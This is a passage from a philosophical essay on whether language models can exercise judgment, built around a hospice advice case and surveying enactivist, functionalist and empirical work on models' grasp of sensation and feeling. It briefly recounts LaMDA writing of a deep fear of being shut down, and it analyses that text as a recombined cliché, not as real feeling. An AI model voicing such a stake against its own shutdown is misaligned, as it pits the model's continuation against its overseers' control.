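Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, explain the same success by looking at human speech. They begin with an answer GPT-3 wrote to a survey about the Covid pandemic. It describes feeling more anxious, having intrusive thoughts about the virus, and finding these experiences strange and unfamiliar. Nothing in the answer shows that a person didn't write it, and they wanted to know how a system that had never lived through a pandemic could produce it.

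Their explanation is that people rely on ready-made patterns far more than they notice. We usually start a sentence with only a rough idea of where it is going, and the opening words suggest some continuations and exclude others. Familiar phrases help us think and feel as well as communicate, so the patterns in our writing retain the outlines of how we make sense of things. A model picks up those outlines and rearranges them, much as an artist makes a collage from cut-outs.

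They also compare language to a glove shaped by generations of moving hands. The glove guides what a speaker's hand can do inside it, but when a model writes, the glove moves with no hand inside.

The idea also explains some of the models' most unsettling output. In 2022 a Google engineer came to believe that the company's model LaMDA was sentient, after it wrote of a very deep fear of being shut down. Durt and colleagues point out that frightened computers are an old cliché, best known from HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. LaMDA combined this cliché with another, the confession of something never said aloud before. They add that much human talk is no more original, and conclude that "convincing talk of subjective experience does not require subjective experience".

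This argument is persuasive about LaMDA's fear and about the survey, where a typical answer is a good answer. Advice is harder to explain this way. "He knows you love him" could be said to any family, and a collage of such phrases would comfort many of them. But suggesting a short break from the treatment, with a date to revisit the decision, helps only if it fits this man's illness and wishes. Something has to select the pieces that suit his case, and selecting what matters is a large part of judgment. The patterns explain where the pieces come from better than how they are selected.

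Durt and colleagues partly recognise this. Dreyfus had argued that storing millions of facts would never give a computer common sense, because the real problem was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation. Durt and colleagues accept that models now often do know this, in a practical sense of "know", and that arguments about the limits of AI from Dreyfus, Searle and Harnad therefore need revising as well as updating. Those critics had assumed that only a system with understanding could produce the kind of language models now produce. Durt and colleagues drop that assumption but still deny that models understand. Froese, one of the three, later came to think that enactivists can't drop the assumption so easily.

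### Froese's dilemma

In *The Blind Spot* (2024), Thompson and the physicists Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser maintain that no AI system comes close to realizing relevance, or picking out what matters from the endless facts of a situation. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, Froese replies that their position gets much of its force from the failures of earlier AI, and that language models have since overcome the problem of commonsense knowledge in practice. If the daughter tells a current model about the parking, her father's cat and the fact that he has stopped asking for the football results, it may well pick out the football and ask whether he has seemed low, and so by any outward measure find what was relevant.

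Froese's challenge can be set out as three claims that enactivists have wanted to hold together:

1. Competent use of language requires sense-making.
2. Sense-making requires a living body.
3. Language models, which have no living body, do not use language competently.

The third claim follows from the other two, and Froese takes it to be false. If it is, at least one of the other two must be false too. Either language models make sense of things without a living body, or competence with language does not require sense-making.

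The second option is the more obvious one for an enactivist, and the paper on patterns comes close to it. Froese thinks enactivists would give up too much by taking it. They treat sense-making as the basis of all cognition, rather than as one mental ability among many. *Embodiment and sense-making in autism* defines it as "the enactive notion of cognition in general", and *Levels and Norm-Development* includes language among its four levels, along with the life of the organism, perception and movement, and bodily interaction with others. If a system can handle language without any sense-making, the theory no longer explains language, which is one of the things it set out to explain. Froese also argues that a strict separation would undermine the central claim of Frank, Thompson and Gleiser that human cognition is intertwined with lived experience. If we accept that a model can find what matters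 in the father's case without living through anything, it is harder to insist that the nurse finds it because of what she has lived through.

He therefore takes the other option and proposes that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, with a distinctive embodiment that technology provides. In his view, enactivists should now work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life, and they can use the models to help.

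This preserves the link between language and sense-making, but it leaves sense-making without much content. Sugar is good for a bacterium, and Froese needs to identify something that is comparably good or bad for a model. Otherwise, calling the model a sense-maker only renames its competence. In the theory, the tie to living bodies also explained why sugar matters to a bacterium while warmth does not matter to a thermostat. Kartasheva, in *Scaling Up Sense-Making in Enactive Cognitive Science*, finds that enactivists have already stretched the concept from single cells to existential concerns without properly connecting the levels, which makes it hard to say where people's dealings with AI belong. Extending the concept to the models themselves would add to the difficulty.

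A defender of the traditional view has better ways to accept the second option than Froese allows. One is to point out that the same result can have different causes. A digital watch keeps time without a spring, but a mechanical watch still needs its spring. Human language could likewise depend on lived experience at every point even if a model produces equally good sentences by other means. This reply keeps the claim about people but gives up the general claim that all cognition is sense-making, and with it the argument that a model can't judge because it has no body.

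The defender might also reply that competent language requires sense-making, but that it doesn't have to take place in the system that gives the answer. A sailor can safely follow a chart along a coast she has never surveyed, but only because someone surveyed it. Similarly, the model can answer the daughter because many people have nursed the dying, made sense of what they saw and written some of it down. Barandiaran and Almendros's library and the empty glove both fit this reply, which still treats living bodies as the source of whatever the model knows about what matters.

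I think this is the most promising reply, and unlike most of the enactive case it makes a prediction.

If models rely on other people's written accounts of experience, they should do well where many people have written carefully about what they went through. They should do worse where few have, or where a case depends on something that people notice but seldom write down. If models did just as well in those cases, defenders of this reply would have to accept that result. They would also have to accept that, where many careful accounts exist, the model's lack of a body gives the daughter no reason to doubt its advice.

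## The case that functional competence is enough

According to the reply about borrowed experience, the credit for a model's good advice belongs to the people who nursed the dying and wrote down what they learned. Defenders of functional competence think the model deserves some of that credit. A nurse also learns most of what she knows from other people, and we still consider her judgment her own.

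Their argument starts from how people recognise judgment in one another. The nurse's colleagues trust her because she notices what matters in a case and gives it roughly the right weight. She changes her advice when an important fact changes, and she ignores irrelevant facts. After seeing her do this in enough cases, including some unusual ones, they conclude that she has good judgment without examining her nervous system. Maturana applied the same kind of test when he took effective action as the sign of cognition. If a model did as well as the nurse over the same range of cases, it would meet the standard her colleagues applied to her. Anyone who still denied that it had judgment would have to name a further requirement and explain why nobody checked whether the nurse met it.

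### Roles and materials

Functionalism is the theory of mind behind much of this thinking. Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, describes it as the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system. This role includes what causes the state, what behaviour it leads to and how it combines with other states. Nausea, for example, might be the state caused by bad food or certain drugs that makes a person stop eating, lie still and want it to end. On this view, whatever plays that role is nausea, whether in neurons or in something else.

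Philosophers call this last possibility multiple realizability. Hilary Putnam, who developed functionalism in the 1960s, pointed out that an octopus can presumably feel pain even though its brain is very different from ours. He also compared the mind to software that can run on different machines, though Gonçalves notes that functionalists need not accept the comparison.

If the nurse retired after thirty years and a routine scan then found an unknown material in place of her neurons, her colleagues would be astonished, but they would hardly conclude that she had lacked judgment in her work with families. Intuitions like this strongly support functionalism. But the nurse still ate, slept, worried and went to funerals, so an enactivist could agree that she had judgment. A language model differs from her in both its material and its life, and the example shows only that judgment doesn't require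 neurons.

### Turing's convention and Dennett's stance

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing gave the classic reason for asking only about performance. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, on this view, the only way to be certain that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. He observed that people avoid arguing about this forever by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

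Turing then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner suggests changing "a summer's day" to "a spring day", and the machine objects that the line would not scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a long conversation of this quality as an easy contrivance.

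This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty. But we have a reason to extend the convention to other people that doesn't depend on their conversation, since each of us knows from our own case that someone with a human body and brain can have feelings. With a language model, we have only its conversation to go on. Turing admitted that consciousness is mysterious, but thought he could answer his question without resolving the mystery. His reply therefore supports assessing the model's judgment by its answers, and leaves open whether it feels anything for the dying man.

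Daniel Dennett turned something like Turing's convention into a theory. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and can see that its queen is in danger. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that if the stance reliably predicts what a system does in a wide range of circumstances, the system really has beliefs and desires, because having them consists only in being predictable in this way.

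The daughter could take this stance toward the model to predict its advice, which nobody could do by multiplying out billions of weights. Suppose she adds that her father would give up several weeks of life to be clear-headed at the wedding. If the model has grasped what matters to him, its advice should move toward stopping the treatment, unless he would then die before the wedding.

Language models raise a difficulty for Dennett that chess computers do not. A model asked to speak first as a strict doctor and then as an anxious son may give opposite advice, and both characters may be predictable. Someone taking the intentional stance would then attribute two sets of beliefs to one system, with no obvious way to tell which is the model's own. The nurse can play parts too, but once she stops, her colleagues can find out what she thinks. A defender of functional competence should therefore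 require some stability as well as good answers, so that the advice does not change just because the daughter asks in a different tone.

### Thinking without senses

The senses are one candidate for the further requirement. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against the claim that thinking requires having been able to sense at some time. His central case of thinking is judging, but by this he means accepting that something is so, which is simpler than deciding what a dying man should do.

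Chalmers's counterexample is a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. Avicenna imagined something similar in the eleventh century, a man created floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs, who would still know that he existed. Chalmers's pure thinker starts with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers holds that because we seem able to conceive of such a being, we should count it as possible unless someone finds a reason why it isn't.

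He then considers theories that might supply a reason, and finds that each has a weak version that applies to some thoughts and a strong version that applies to all of them. For example, the ordinary concept of red plausibly involves the senses, but it is much less plausible that the concept of two does. Similarly, bodily action may be part of some thinking, as enactivists say, but a proof about primes doesn't seem to need it.

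An enactivist can answer that we only seem to conceive of the pure thinker, much as people who knew no chemistry could seem to conceive of water without hydrogen. Chalmers allows that scientists might discover a hidden essence of thinking, in which case his pure thinker would only be "schminking". But he thinks a machine that schminked would be on a par with a person who thinks. By the same reasoning, the daughter would lose little if the model fell short of judgment only in this sense.

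A language model has more to go on than a pure thinker because it receives text. Chalmers argues that a being whose only contact with the world was language could think about Barack Obama, much as newspaper readers do. He adds that it could not fully master some concepts, such as "painful". He makes a good case that a machine without senses could think about prime numbers and presidents, but the hospice case involves the kind of concepts he says it could not fully master.

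He doubts that the gap has to affect performance. He reports that the text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well on standardized exams as the version that also took images, although law exams, for example, have few questions about bodily sensations such as nausea. He also discusses Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black and white room. Seeing red after she leaves may help her answer questions she used to find difficult, but a perfect reasoner might already have been able to answer them all. This suggests that the nurse's own sickness plays a modest role. It may help her because she can't keep ten thousand patients' accounts in mind, and a system that can draw on that many might not need the help.

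Chalmers does not argue that current models think, only that their lack of senses is no reason to deny it.

### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further and conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires of its own. They start with something any user can observe, that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then argue from links between mental states, such as that answering a question requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and doing something on purpose requires an intention. They leave consciousness out and say explicitly that they are not functionalists. They treat what models do as evidence of a mind, and offer no theory of what a mind consists in.

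Cappelen and Dever also identify two common mistakes. The first is to conclude that a language model does nothing but predict text because it predicts text. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. The second is to treat poor performance as proof that there is no mind. Children make things up and walk away mid-conversation, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. They add that perfect performance doesn't establish a rich mental life either, so their own argument has to rest on the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers, rather than on how well it performs.

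That observation is the weak point, because critics will say that a model "answers" only as a calculator does, in a sense that requires no knowledge. Cappelen and Dever argue that people who say ChatGPT understands them mean it literally and sincerely. They may be right about how people talk, but sincere claims can still be false, as when people said that the sun went round the earth.

Evidence from inside the models could support the first steps of the argument better than the later ones. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) compares language models with several theories of what it takes to represent the world, and finds that the models do represent it. It leaves open whether their dispositions to act are robust enough for them to count as having desires and intentions. If this is right, a model may well believe that the father's treatment is making him sick, but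 it is less clear that the model wants anything for him.

### The argument in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models have general intelligence, which they define informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. This requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each. Johnson, in the University of California's account of the article, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation. The next includes olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems and competent practical reasoning, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. According to the article, the leading models already meet the first two.

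Chen and colleagues reason from this evidence as people reason about each other. We infer that someone understands from what they say and do, without examining their brain. We do so because understanding explains the whole pattern better than luck or memorised phrases would. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation, and a doctor makes one when diagnosing pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray.

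Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that models have no bodies by arguing that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They add that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and his paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. These examples are good evidence that intelligence does not require movement, but they do little to answer the enactive objection, because Hawking had a living body and much to lose, and the brain in the vat is alive too. Only the alien resembles a language model, and an enactivist would want to know more about the alien.

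They answer the objection about agency by saying that an oracle can be intelligent even if it speaks only when someone consults it. They think that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but not for intelligence. Commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Will Conner objected that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and that the oracle example merely assumes otherwise. His objection matters somewhat in practice for judgment. An oracle could answer the daughter's question about the treatment, but a good nurse might also see her crying in the corridor and raise a question she had not thought to ask.

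Chen and colleagues take a position on experience close to Turing's. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that they say we can't know what it is like to be a language model, but we can't know another person's experience either.

Several critics replied that this comparison leaves out what we know about how models work. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, accuses Chen and colleagues of treating people and models as black boxes and comparing their outputs. He says we don't fully know how human minds work, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. Since this mechanism is enough to explain what models do, he argues, we don't need to add intelligence to the explanation. He would accept that a machine was intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

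Any physical system could eventually fail this test. If neuroscientists one day explained all of a nurse's behaviour by the firing of her neurons, she would still be intelligent. Knowing how a system was trained is also different from knowing how the trained system works. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a system trained on prediction does nothing but predict. Bergen, a co-author of the *Nature* article, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) criticises at greater length arguments that try to debunk model minds in this way.

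Vannacci has a stronger argument if he means only that a machine's history affects how we should interpret its performance. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, compares this to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not in a town full of people who make convincing wax apples. Salvaggio adds that engineers design models to produce the signs that functionalists look for. This is a reason to test models on cases that nobody trained them to handle, and good performance on those cases would resolve the worry.

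In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, an essay for Catholic World Report, the philosopher Edward Feser argues that this definition of intelligence is circular if "cognitive" tasks are tasks that require intelligence, and too broad because a good imitation of intelligence would satisfy it. Similarly, someone who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that a nugget isn't pyrite. Feser thinks intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, skill at mathematics or language normally results from this capacity but isn't the same thing.

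Feser is right that success at a list of tasks can't by itself rule out imitation. But he then says we already know that AI only imitates, because its designers built it to process symbols without regard to their meaning. That is the claim in dispute, so he begs the question too, as one of his readers pointed out. His objection also has less force if judgment is defined as settling a case by weighing what matters in it, since that definition describes an activity, not a list of results. The dispute is then whether a model weighs anything or only writes what people write after weighing what matters.

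*Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question in *Nature* than to the answer. The question is too general, at least for the daughter. Aristotle's gifted young mathematician was intelligent, but the daughter would have been unwise to take his advice about her father.

### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, now called Blockhead, that gives perfect answers without understanding anything. Suppose a huge team writes down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour, and the machine stores them all. When the daughter types her question, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and sends her the next line. When she replies, it finds one that begins with the whole exchange so far. The advice is excellent because capable people wrote it. Maudlin uses the example against Chen and colleagues, and says that only the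 people who programmed such a machine would be intelligent.

Nobody could build a lookup table that covers every possible conversation. If just ten words could sensibly come next at each point, a 100-word conversation could go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because even a merely possible table shows that good output isn't the same thing as intelligence. He is right, and this defeats the boldest version of the case for functional competence, which holds that right answers are enough however a system arrives at them.

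Functionalists can accept the example, because they care about the roles of internal states as well as the output. When the nurse learns that the father wants to be at the wedding, that one belief affects what she says about the treatment, the painkillers and the journey. In the table, each of those replies is a separate entry, and no single state produces them all. The table's impossible size also matters as evidence about real models, which have to compress their training text, as Barandiaran and Almendros pointed out.

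Research on language models supports the view that they are more than lookup tables. Millière and Buckner point out that models produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. In one experiment they describe, models trained only on sentences in which the subject stood next to its verb still made the two agree when many words came between them. In another, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, and the model became worse at agreement. The model had been using an internal state to make subjects and verbs agree, and a lookup table has no internal state with such a role.

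In the comments on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, Buckner argued against the sceptical claim that models only interpolate, meaning that they do well on cases similar to those in their training and badly elsewhere. He argued that interpolation is hard even to define for systems of this size, and that it explains poorly how models pick up new patterns in the middle of a conversation. He was still less optimistic than Chen and colleagues, and thought critics should ask instead about emotional understanding, the effects of having a body, and the lack of individual lived experience.

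These findings show that a language model isn't a lookup table. They don't yet show that it judges, because the question of whether the father should continue his treatment can't be settled by a rule, as subject-verb agreement can. Researchers could in principle use the same method to study judgment. They would look for an internal state that represents what the father wants, alter it, and check whether all the advice that should depend on it changes and nothing else does.

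### Storms and sums

Searle raised a different objection to arguments from performance. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves everyone dry, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. The usual reply is that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A program that simulates a person adding 17 and 25 gets 42, and someone could use that answer to pay a bill. A computer can produce the result of a sum because that result is information, but it can't produce the water that makes streets wet in a storm.

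Feser compares AI with stage magic. However good a conjuror's methods become, he says, they can produce only the appearance of magic. But something is a mere imitation only if it leaves something out. When a conjuror saws a woman in half, we call it an illusion because she is still in one piece afterwards. When an AI gives excellent advice, it is hard to find anything missing from the advice itself.

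Judgment seems to have some parts that a simulation can actually carry out, as it can a sum, and others that it can only describe, as it can a storm. Noticing what matters, weighing it and reaching a verdict all lead to advice, which the daughter can use wherever it came from. Being troubled for weeks because the advice turned out badly is more like the storm, since describing that feeling doesn't make anyone feel it. Whether people find the simulation incomplete depends on whether they think being troubled is part of judging or only accompanies it.

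A program can simulate the wrong thing, even in the part of judgment that resembles a sum. A program that copied only the look of arithmetic, with neat columns of digits, would get most sums wrong. A contributor at Leiter Reports says that law professors have found language models deciding cases more like law students than like judges. He suggests that models learn from written opinions, which often leave out the real grounds for a decision. Such a model would simulate how judges justify their decisions and would be a poor guide to how they make them. Salvaggio observes that code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. Advice about a dying man can't be checked this way, and it may take many varied cases to tell whether a model has learned to weigh considerations or to write as if it had.

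### Self-maintenance as a function

Enactivists usually reject functionalism, because they think cognition requires a living body and functionalists say the material doesn't matter. Gonçalves argues that this is a misunderstanding. Maturana and Varela defined life by its organization, and any material that supported the same organization would do. On his reading, enactivism is itself a kind of functionalism, in which a system's essential function is to keep itself going while making sense of its surroundings. A silicon system that performed this function would be alive and have cognition.

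Gonçalves finds support in how the theory developed. Autopoiesis requires a self-made boundary, which is hard to find in a whole animal because skin performs only some of a cell membrane's functions. Later enactivists therefore turned to autonomy, which requires only that a system's processes depend on and regenerate one another. Gonçalves sees this as a functionalist move because it puts organization ahead of structure. He even counts a person thinking with a notebook as an autonomous system. That stretches the idea a long way, since the notebook does nothing to regenerate the person, even if the person's thinking may keep the notes up to date.

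His main point does not depend on the notebook, and it also answers the objection about storms. An artificial heart made of plastic and metal pumps blood but a simulated heart does not, so pumping is a function that many materials can perform but no simulation can. Self-maintenance is the same kind of function. A language model can describe how a cell repairs its membrane without repairing anything, so Froese, who suggested that models are a new kind of sense-maker, would have to identify something that they actually maintain.

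Enactivists and functionalists can agree that a machine might have a mind and still disagree about the daughter's model. Gonçalves shows that self-maintenance could be one of the functions that make up a mind. To rule out the model's judgment, an enactivist would also have to show that weighing a man's last weeks against his sickness depends on self-maintenance. It might not, just as pumping blood does not depend on the heart being made of muscle.

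## What text can teach about sensation, pain and feeling

A nurse who has had nausea knows from her own body that it comes in waves and that the smell of dinner can bring it back. People have also written about this. If their writing contains most of what she learned, a language model could have learned it too, and critics who say its advice suffers because it has no body would have to identify something else it lacks. If models learn about sensations from people's descriptions, they should do worse with sensations that few people have described.

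### Comparing a model's colours with a person's

Nobody can inspect another person's experience of red, so psychologists ask how experiences relate to one another. They show people pairs of colours and ask how similar the two are, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. A language model gets the same question with a written label in place of each colour. These invented ratings show how researchers compare the answers:

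| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| orange, yellow | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| red, yellow | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| red, blue | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| yellow, blue | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| orange, blue | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The last row gives the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

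Here x is people's rating of a pair, y is the model's, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over the six pairs. The correlation, r, is high when people and the model rate the same pairs above their own averages. Model A's ratings are all 0.2 lower than people's, but they rise and fall exactly as people's do. The top and bottom of the fraction both come to 0.42, so r is 1. Model B puts red next to blue, which cuts the top to 0.14 and r to 0.33.

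People also disagree with one another, so a correlation of 1 is too strict a target. Researchers estimate a fairer target, called the human ceiling, by splitting the raters into two groups and correlating the groups' average ratings.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, used this method with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They imagine explorers on a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only a huge archive of text, and ask how much of the inhabitants' senses the explorers could reconstruct. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten answers for every pair. The highest correlations with human ratings were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of musical instruments. People's agreement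 with one another was 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, about the same as GPT-4's agreement with people. The models also rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do.

Part of the match may come from the labels, because a model could work out some similarities by arithmetic. The code for pure red, #FF0000, specifies full red with no green or blue, and a tone of 880 hertz has twice the frequency of one at 440. Words like "quinine" and "oboe" contain no numbers to calculate with, and the models did worst on taste and timbre.

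Even a perfect match would cover only the relations between sensations. The two communities with the swapped dictionary could fill in identical similarity tables, because swapping pain and comfort leaves the difference between them unchanged. A model can therefore learn from text how sensations relate to one another without learning what any of them feels like. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, found such relations inside small open models, where colour codes form a rough circle like the colour wheel. They warn that the resemblance is not evidence of human-like perception.

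### Flowers, torsos and smells

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much wider range of knowledge. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two large surveys. In one, 829 people rated qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine each word is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses and through movements of five parts of the body. For "flower", the questions include how much one experiences it by smelling and how much by moving the torso.

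Xu and colleagues counted a model as matching people if it agreed with individuals about as well as individuals agreed with one another. The models matched people in 16 of 28 comparisons on general features such as pleasantness, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six matches on the senses and movement. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, and their advantage over the text-only models was greatest on features related to sight, though they may have differed from those models in other ways. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have done poorly on movement either because people seldom describe how they move, which would fit the prediction about borrowed experience, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

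In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4 also matched individuals on interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body, including nausea. A high interoception rating for "nausea" means only that people feel it inside them. Someone who had never felt sick could give the same rating, so the result is less encouraging for the hospice case than it sounds.

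Newer models have largely overcome the weakness on the senses but not the one on movement. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, used a different survey and had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 features. They also had the models list the first four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract words. The table gives three leading models' correlations with people:

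| Model | Rating the senses | Rating movement | Rating emotion, thought and morality | Free listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

On free listing, the best of the 21 models scored 0.38, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.97. The models listed more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models show this knowledge when a question names it, but don't draw on it unprompted as people do.

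That matters for judgment, because much of the skill is noticing what nobody has pointed out. A model might rate the misery of nausea as people do and still fail to mention it when the daughter asks about "treatment" in general. But giving four associations with a single word is a very different task from writing a page of advice, and a model's list can differ from people's lists without being wrong.

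Smell is a cleaner test of the prediction because people write a great deal about coffee and very little about mixtures of unfamiliar chemicals. In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,010 questions, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.4%. Given lists of the chemicals that everyday things give off, three models correctly identified 80% of the sources, such as chocolate, leather and beer. When asked how similar two mixtures smell to people, no model scored above 35%, while guessing among the four possible answers would score 25%. The models judged by shared ingredients, so they failed almost completely when two mixtures smelled alike but had few chemicals in common. These results fit the prediction well, but a person who had only the lists of chemicals might do no better.

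Adding a sense does not automatically close such gaps. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) compared ratings of how words sound from eight models that take in sound with people's ratings. The best model's correlation was 0.47, against a human ceiling of 0.84. More training on people's answers may help, since *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which models improved substantially after training on some of the human ratings. Models trained this way would again be learning about bodies from what people report.

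### Colour for people who have never seen it

People blind from birth also have to learn about colour from others. In one study by Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University, blind people understood as well as sighted people did that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (summarised by the National Eye Institute, 2021). The group's findings contradict a common view since John Locke, that people born blind could learn that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding.

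Blind people make some mistakes about how animals look. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 blind people with two groups of sighted people. Blind and sighted people largely agreed about animals' size, shape and texture. They disagreed most about colour, although sighted people found it the easiest of these features to put into words. Blind people seemed to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, rather than remember descriptions. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups knew elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows.

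The result for colour suggests that text can leave out information that would be easy to write down. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in a published reply that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. One possible reason is that people seldom mention what everyone present can see. The same may be true in a hospice, where a nurse's notes might record a dose of medicine but not the look on a patient's face when lunch arrives.

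Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind people, sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 to estimate how many colours each of 60 objects, such as a fairy tale book or an instruction manual, was likely to have. Sighted people's estimates correlated on average at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and blind people's at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 gave a similar reason for the book, but its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", a phrase that fits the people it learned from but not the model, which had never seen anything.

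Blind people came closer to sighted people than GPT-4 did, despite having heard and read far less language. But, as Harnad insists, blind people have other senses to build on. They have handled books and sweets, they were once children, and they can ask a sighted friend about anything they don't understand. GPT-4's score is better evidence about a system with no senses, and it suggests that text alone carries a fair amount of the same knowledge.

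### Judging pain without having felt it

A few people are born unable to feel pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared 12 of them with healthy volunteers in *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006). The patients rated the pain of events described in words much as the volunteers did, and were about as good at recognising pain in faces. But their ratings were lower and more varied than the volunteers' when they watched videos of people getting hurt without crying out or grimacing. Unlike the volunteers' judgments of other people's pain, the patients' judgments depended strongly on their emotional empathy.

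Danziger's group later scanned the brains of people with this condition. According to *Walking a fine line*, two regions that respond when healthy people see someone in pain also responded in these patients. *Pain suffering and the self* discusses them alongside people born without a limb, who seem to understand another person's injury to that limb by inference rather than by echoing it in their own bodies.

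These patients knew fear, grief and exhaustion, and they had grown up among people who cried when they fell, so a model might do worse than they did. Their results still suggest where a model might fail. They did well with written descriptions, which is what the daughter gives the model. But if her father hides his sickness and she leaves it out, the model is in the same position as the patients watching silent videos.

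Having felt pain doesn't make someone a reliable judge of it. *Individual Differences and Similarities in the Judgement of Facial Pain* cites a study that compared heart patients' ratings of their own pain with their nurses' estimates. The estimates were accurate 60% of the time, too low 27.6% and too high 12.4%. Chronic pain may even reduce empathy. People with spinal cord injuries scored lower than healthy people on concern for others and on taking their perspective, and *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* attributes some of this difference to chronic pain, although the injury itself may also have contributed.

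*Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* casts doubt on the idea that we judge someone's pain by consulting the matching part of our own body. A sham painkilling gel reduced the pain that the study's 45 participants felt in the right hand, but they did not rate pain in pictures of right hands any lower. The nurse may therefore rely less on her own sensations than on what she has learned to look for, some of which is in textbooks.

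### Emotion inside a model

Researchers can also look inside language models for feelings, or at least for representations of them. A common method is to have a model process many passages about, say, a frightened person, record the activity in its network and subtract the activity that other passages produce. The difference is a list of numbers called an emotion vector. In a technique called steering, researchers add this vector to the network's activity while the model writes about something else and see whether its behaviour changes.

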